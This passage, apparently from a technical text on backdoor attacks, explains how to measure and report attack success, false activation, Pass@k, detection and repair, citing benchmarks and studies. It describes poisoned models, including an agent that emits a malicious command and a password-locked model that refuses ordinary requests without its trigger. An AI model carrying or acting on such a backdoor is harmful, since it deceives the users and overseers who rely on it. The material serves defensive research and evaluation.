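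The target output was also a single fixed command, which the model only had to memorise and reproduce. The researchers leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could teach a model behaviour that has to adapt to the situation, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program the agent edits.

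## Measuring whether the attack works

With the ordinary-string trigger, the largest model in the agent experiments had a Pass@32 of 92.7% but a Pass@1 of 50.9%. To interpret a success rate, a reader therefore needs to know what the researchers counted as a success and how many attempts they allowed.

### Four measurements on one network

For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggered inputs that receive the target label) / (triggered inputs whose true label is not the target),

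with both counts taken over the inputs in the denominator. In the running example, 9,000 test images show something other than an aeroplane. Suppose the backdoored network classifies 8,820 of them as aeroplanes when they carry the white square. The ASR is then 8,820 / 9,000, or 98%. The table compares this network with a clean one, which has the same architecture and training settings but no poisoned data. The counts are invented but realistic.

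| Measurement | Out of | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy: correct labels without the square | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,370 (93.7%) |
| ASR: other images with the square labelled "aeroplane" | 9,000 | 50 (0.6%) | 8,820 (98.0%) |
| The same, with aeroplane images included | 10,000 | 990 (9.9%) | 9,820 (98.2%) |
| False activation: other images without the square labelled "aeroplane" | 9,000 | 48 (0.5%) | 54 (0.6%) |

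The third row shows why researchers should leave out the target class. The square has no effect on the clean network, which classifies 940 of the 1,000 aeroplanes correctly. If these count as successes, a network without a backdoor has an ASR of nearly 10%. Counting them barely changes the result for a strong attack, but it can make a failed attack look weakly successful.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested triggers on clean networks and got ASRs of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which they describe as close to random chance. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 79%, so if its errors were evenly spread, it would assign the target label to only about 2% of images from other classes. The 10% ASR therefore suggests that they also counted images from the target class.

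The poison accounts for 97.4 percentage points, the difference between the two ASRs in the second row. The comparison with a clean model matters more when the trigger can change the label by itself, as some text triggers do.

The number of test inputs limits how precise an ASR can be. With 9,000 images, an ASR of 98% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 100 prompts, a measured ASR of 8% is compatible with a true value from about 4% to 15%. These margins account only for the choice of test inputs. A second network trained on the same poisoned data could have a quite different ASR.

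### Clean accuracy and false activation

To measure how much the backdoor lowers accuracy on the ordinary task, researchers subtract the backdoored network's accuracy from the clean network's, which gives 0.3 points in the example. They need to train the clean network themselves, because a published accuracy may come from different settings. Abad, Franch and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 reached 79.04% on CIFAR-10, and the version with a patch backdoor reached 78.90%. *BackdoorBench* lists 93.65% for a similar network. If that figure were used as the baseline, the backdoor would seem to reduce accuracy by almost 15 points instead of 0.14.

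A small average drop can also hide a large drop in one class. In the example, the backdoored network makes 30 more mistakes than the clean one. If all 30 are on images of ships, accuracy on ships falls by three points. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each label to images of each class, would show this.

False activation is the share of inputs outside the target class that produce the target without the trigger. The backdoored network in the table classifies 54 such images as the target, only six more than the clean network. A result of zero does not rule out a low rate of false activation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, none of 300 ordinary requests produced the malicious command. A model that produced it for 1% of such requests would still produce none in 300 about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

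Ordinary test images rarely contain anything like the trigger, so researchers should also test patterns that resemble it. *BackdoorBench* tested networks trained on a patch in one of five positions by placing the patch in each of the five. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with one in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. This result did not hold on CIFAR-100.

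The researchers made similar grids for blended images and stripes, varying the trigger's strength in training and testing. Strong test triggers often activated backdoors trained with weaker ones, while weak test triggers mostly failed. Networks generally responded to a wider range of triggers when the poisoning rate was higher. The usual ASR is measured only with matching training and test triggers, so it doesn't show how precisely the network has learned the trigger.

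### Reporting several backdoors

With several backdoors, each trigger-target pair needs its own ASR. Suppose an attacker plants ten, of which nine have an ASR of 99% and one has an ASR of 5%. The mean is 89.6%, the same as if all ten worked on 89.6% of images. But a thief who needs to be identified as one particular manager would usually fail if that required the backdoor with the 5% ASR. Researchers should report the lowest ASR and the number of backdoors above a stated threshold as well as the mean. In Schneider and colleagues' attack on 1,000 classes, for example, the median class had an ASR of 100% and the worst had 0%.

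The lowest ASR across backdoors is meaningful only if researchers test each backdoor on enough inputs. If every one of 1,000 backdoors had a true ASR of 95% and researchers tested each on 50 images, the lowest measured ASR would typically be about 82% by chance. They can avoid this by using new images to retest the backdoors that scored lowest.

A matrix of triggers against targets shows how the model classified the images on which the attack failed. In the table, a white square should produce "aeroplane", a grey one "cat" and a black one "truck". The results are invented and cover the 7,000 test images from the other seven classes, so no image already belongs to a target class.

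| Trigger | Aeroplane | Cat | Truck | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, for aeroplane | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Grey, for cat | 61% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Black, for truck | 0% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

The mean ASR is 77%, and the grey square's own ASR is 36%. The matrix shows that the network detects the grey square in 97% of images but usually responds as if it were white, which is called cross-activation. The ASRs alone could also be explained by a grey square too faint to detect. To fix cross-activation, the attacker would need to make the two shades more different rather than make the grey square easier to see.

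If all the triggers share one target, they all fill the same column and the matrix can't show cross-activation. Researchers then have to train a network with one trigger and test it with the others. For an all-to-all attack, they need a row for each true class, because the trigger's target depends on the class.

### Deciding what counts as success in generated text

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the output matches the target label, but researchers have to define success for generated text. *Shared Latent Structures* uses a different rule for each behaviour. For harmful answers, it uses another language model, LlamaGuard3, to judge each response. When the attacker wants the model to refuse harmless requests, an explicit refusal counts as success. For biased answers, the response has to follow the target format.

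These rules can miss partial successes. An evasive answer with no explicit refusal could still be useless to the person who asked. A rule can also count too many answers as successes, as it would if Tan and colleagues had treated every answer beginning with "Sure" as harmful.

A judge model makes mistakes of its own. If r is the true share of harmful answers, the measured share is

r · (share of harmful answers it detects) + (1 − r) · (share of harmless answers it flags).

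Suppose the judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A backdoor with a true ASR of 80% then has a measured ASR of 73%, while a model that never gives harmful answers has a measured ASR of 5%. Running the same judge on a clean model's answers shows how often it flags harmless ones. People have to check a sample of the answers by hand to find the harmful ones it misses.

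Some backdoors reverse the usual pattern, so the model behaves normally only when the trigger is present. In *Shared Latent Structures*, a password-locked model refuses ordinary requests unless the prompt contains the password. It performs poorly on untriggered prompts by design, so a drop in clean accuracy wouldn't mean that the attack had failed. Researchers need to state which behaviour they expect with and without the trigger before they calculate any rates.

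### The number of attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Pass@1 is the average chance that one answer shows the target behaviour, and Pass@k is the share of prompts with at least one success in k answers. If every answer has the same independent chance p of success,

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 32, Pass@32 is about 27.5%. The same backdoor could therefore appear in one paper with a success rate of 1% and in another with 27.5%.

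The formula fails when some prompts are much easier than others. If a model always gives the malicious answer to 10 of 1,000 prompts and never to the rest, Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both 1%. The largest agent with the rare-string trigger had a Pass@1 of 1.8%, which would give a Pass@32 of about 44% if all prompts were equally easy. The measured Pass@32 was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of prompts. Differences between the three training runs may account for part of the gap.

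Researchers who have sampled n answers to a prompt, c of them successful, can also estimate Pass@k for a smaller k:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 32 answers gives an estimated Pass@8 of 25%. Averaging this over prompts makes results comparable with those of a paper that sampled only eight answers.

The right measure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who hides a trigger in a log that the agent reads once has one attempt, so Pass@1 is the better measure. Pass@32 is more relevant if the attacker can repeat the request until it works. The clean-model control has to use the same number of attempts, since a clean model that gives a target-like answer 0.1% of the time would have a Pass@32 of about 3%.

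### BackdoorBench and benchmarks for other data

Researchers who propose a new attack often compare it with only a few earlier ones, using their own choice of networks and settings. *BackdoorBench* provides shared code for the whole procedure. The user supplies a function that adds the trigger to an image, a rule for changing the label and a poisoning rate. The software then selects the images to poison, builds the dataset, trains the network, applies a defence and calculates the same measures every time.

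The code includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main evaluation paired 12 attacks with 16 defences at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four architectures. It covered 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations, partly because three of the defences need a type of layer that not every network has.

Without a defence, a higher poisoning rate usually increased the ASR. The ASR rose at first but then fell sharply with increasing poisoning rate against four defences that fine-tune the network on a small set of clean images. In one clean-label attack, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. The researchers think fine-tuning changes a network more when the network fits clean images less well.

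Another defence searches for poisoned samples by comparing how quickly the network learns each training image. Against the same attack, none of the 500 images it set aside as suspicious were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. The defence can therefore appear useless or perfect depending on the poisoning rate used in the test.

*BackdoorBench* also varied one or two settings for each attack and one for each defence, and found that most of these methods were sensitive to a few settings. *WaNet*'s other setting had little effect until the grid reached a certain size. For defences that remove neurons, the setting that controls how many to remove strongly affected both the ASR and clean accuracy. If researchers tune their own method and run its rivals with default settings, the comparison may mostly reflect the tuning.

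*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of benchmark to text and audio as well as images. It covers 11 datasets, 17 attacks and seven defences, with audio tasks such as recognising spoken commands and identifying speakers. It can also add noise to the inputs and errors to the labels, since real datasets contain both. Yu and colleagues report that noise made little difference to the attacks but tended to make the defences work better, so tests on carefully prepared data may underestimate some defences. All its tasks are classification, whereas the earlier *BackdoorLLM* and *ELBA-Bench* also cover models that generate free text.

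### Measuring detection and repair

A detector usually scores how suspicious each model or input is. Researchers often summarise these scores as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get, which depends on the chosen threshold and on how common backdoors are.

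In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on 140 text sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI detection competition. Half of the classifiers had backdoors. One detector, PICCOLO, correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms were correct. If only 10 of 1,000 models on a public website had backdoors, the same detector would flag about eight of them and about 40 clean models, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

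A repair should lower the ASR, restore the correct labels of triggered images and preserve clean accuracy. *BackdoorBench* measures the second of these with robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network labels correctly. Suppose a repair lowers the running example's ASR from 98% to 8%. If robust accuracy is now 90%, the network works almost normally. If it is 40%, the trigger rarely turns ships into aeroplanes, but the network still mislabels 60% of triggered images.

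Two scores combine these results, with all values between 0 and 1 and every drop or gain counted as zero if it is negative:

DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

RIR = (gain in robust accuracy − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

DER stands for defence effectiveness rate and RIR for robust improvement rate. If clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.7% in the example, the DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.94, regardless of robust accuracy. If robust accuracy was 2% before the repair, the RIR is 0.68 when it rises to 40% and 0.93 when it rises to 90%.

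Neither score can replace the separate measurements. A repair that makes the network classify every image as "cat" lowers the ASR to zero and clean accuracy to 10%. The network is now useless, but the repair's DER is 0.57, higher than the 0.50 for doing nothing.

In *BackdoorBench*, robust accuracy was harder to restore on datasets with more classes. Most defences also had much lower defence effectiveness ratings (DERs) on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. They easily removed the basic patch attack but had difficulty with the blended attack, which also dates from 2017.

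### What tests of defences leave out

In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% tested their defence only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Without it, readers can't tell whether a low ASR came from removing the backdoor or from damaging the network.

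The review found that 58% of the papers it covered considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. This contradicts the review's introduction, which states that researchers almost never test defences against such an attacker. The count doesn't show how thorough those tests were.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. A defence that worked well on one dataset often failed on another. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which selects clean training data, kept both the attack success rate low (at most 1%) and accuracy high (roughly 66 to 80%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy with Metasift averaged only 12.6%, even when the training data was not poisoned.

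Other defences also harmed clean networks. On CIFAR-100 with no attack, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the defence. Most models that a defender checks will probably have no backdoor, so this harm occurs more often than the benefit. Researchers can measure it only by also running the defence on unpoisoned data, and many papers don't report that test.

Abad and colleagues measure how consistently a defence works across datasets by calculating how far its ASR on each dataset lies from its average ASR. Three defences had values near zero, which should mean high consistency, but two of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost zero and the third failed to run on that dataset. A network that never outputs the target label has an ASR of zero on every dataset, regardless of its accuracy.

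In ten repeated runs of a patch attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Time also limited the evaluation, as the 2,798 completed experiments took more than 170 days of computing and some defences on ImageNet-1K didn't finish within 10 hours. Leaving unfinished runs out of an average can make a slow defence look better than it is in practice.

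Abad and colleagues tested each defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge may have made some look worse than they are. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack can't tune the settings against it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* also reports disappointing results for defences, in a larger study. In its 122,236 experiments with 16 repair methods and eight attacks, most newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

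### Detectors and the attacker's training settings

A detector may work on a benchmark because all the backdoored models in it were made in a similar way. Yan and colleagues tested this by keeping the triggers and tasks the same and changing how intensely the model trained on the poisoned data. They used two text-classification tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, which gave 18 comparisons.

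In 12 of the 18 cases, detection was worse for models trained more or less intensely than the default. At the extreme, one detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. That detector classifies models by statistics of their weights and was trained on examples made with typical settings. More intense training moved the weights outside the range covered by those examples. The other two detectors search for a trigger and had different weaknesses.

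This was hard to predict from the usual measurements, since clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case and every backdoor had an ASR above 70%. An evaluation therefore has to include backdoored models trained in different ways, even if their clean accuracy and ASR are almost identical. Yan and colleagues also suggest using such models to train the detectors.

The study covers one small language model, RoBERTa-base, and attacks that change a label. PICCOLO already detected almost none of the backdoored film-review models trained at the default intensity, so its detection rate there had little room to fall. The results are good evidence that the benchmark was too narrow but don't show how detectors perform on larger models that write text.

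### Other triggers after a repair

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate of the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that this measure misses other patterns that can activate the same backdoor. They compared a network's internal features for images with and without the trigger to find the average direction of change. For each image, they then searched for a small alteration that produced the target label and moved the features in that direction. They call the result an alternative trigger.

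They tested two published repair methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the range of results over several attacks.

| Repair method | Original trigger after repair | Alternative triggers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |

A defender who knew the original trigger could train the network to give triggered images their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to about chance for most attacks, but alternative triggers often still worked. Training on the alternative triggers didn't solve this, because a new search could find more.

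Alternative triggers are hard to distinguish from ordinary adversarial examples, which can fool a network that never had a backdoor. An ordinary search for adversarial examples did about as well as a search guided by the backdoor's direction. On CIFAR-100 with the patch attack, before any repair, the ordinary search succeeded on 98.4% of images and the guided search on 96.3%. Both searches could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, which is a lot for an alteration meant to be small. The guided search also rewards movement in the backdoor's direction, so finding such movement afterwards is weak evidence that fooling the network requires it.

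The reported ASRs of about 10%, 1% and 0.5% on clean networks were for the original trigger, so they don't show how often the search would succeed on a clean network. A matching control would run the same kind of search on clean networks, with the same target and the same limit on the alteration. If the search succeeded on 80% of images for a repaired network and 75% for a clean one, at most five percentage points would be due to what remained of the backdoor.

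*Shared Latent Structures* provides some separate evidence that language models can show a backdoor's behaviour without its trigger. Amplifying one internal feature made a model give the attacker's sentiment label to 89% of clean prompts, and suppressing a different feature reduced that backdoor's ASR by 96%. But an attacker who can only send prompts can't change internal features directly, so these results don't show that another usable trigger exists.

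A low attack success rate (ASR) for the original trigger shows that this trigger no longer works, but the repair may not have removed everything the network learned from the poisoned data. A stronger evaluation would also test related triggers and run the same search on both repaired and clean networks.

### A test for each decision

The table matches each of the five decisions with a test, a control and the error that most often makes the result misleading.

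| Decision | Test | Control | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of backdoors | ASR for every trigger-target pair, the lowest value, and a matrix of triggers against targets | Networks that each have only one of the backdoors, with the same number of poisoned samples for it | Reporting only the mean |
| Trigger function | ASR on new inputs and after ordinary processing, false activation by similar patterns, and a check of how noticeable the trigger is | The same triggered inputs on a clean model | Crediting the backdoor with outputs that a clean model also gives |
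| Poisoning strategy | ASR at several poison counts, with repeated choices of samples | The same number of randomly chosen samples with the same trigger and labels | Treating one lucky selection as an improvement |
| Training protocol | ASR and clean accuracy for each setting, and again after any later training | The same poisoned data under standard settings, and a clean model for each setting | Drawing conclusions from a single run |
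| Evaluation | The same success rule and number of attempts for every model, before and after any defence | A clean model given the same tests, defence and search for triggers | Taking a low ASR for the original trigger as proof that the backdoor is gone |
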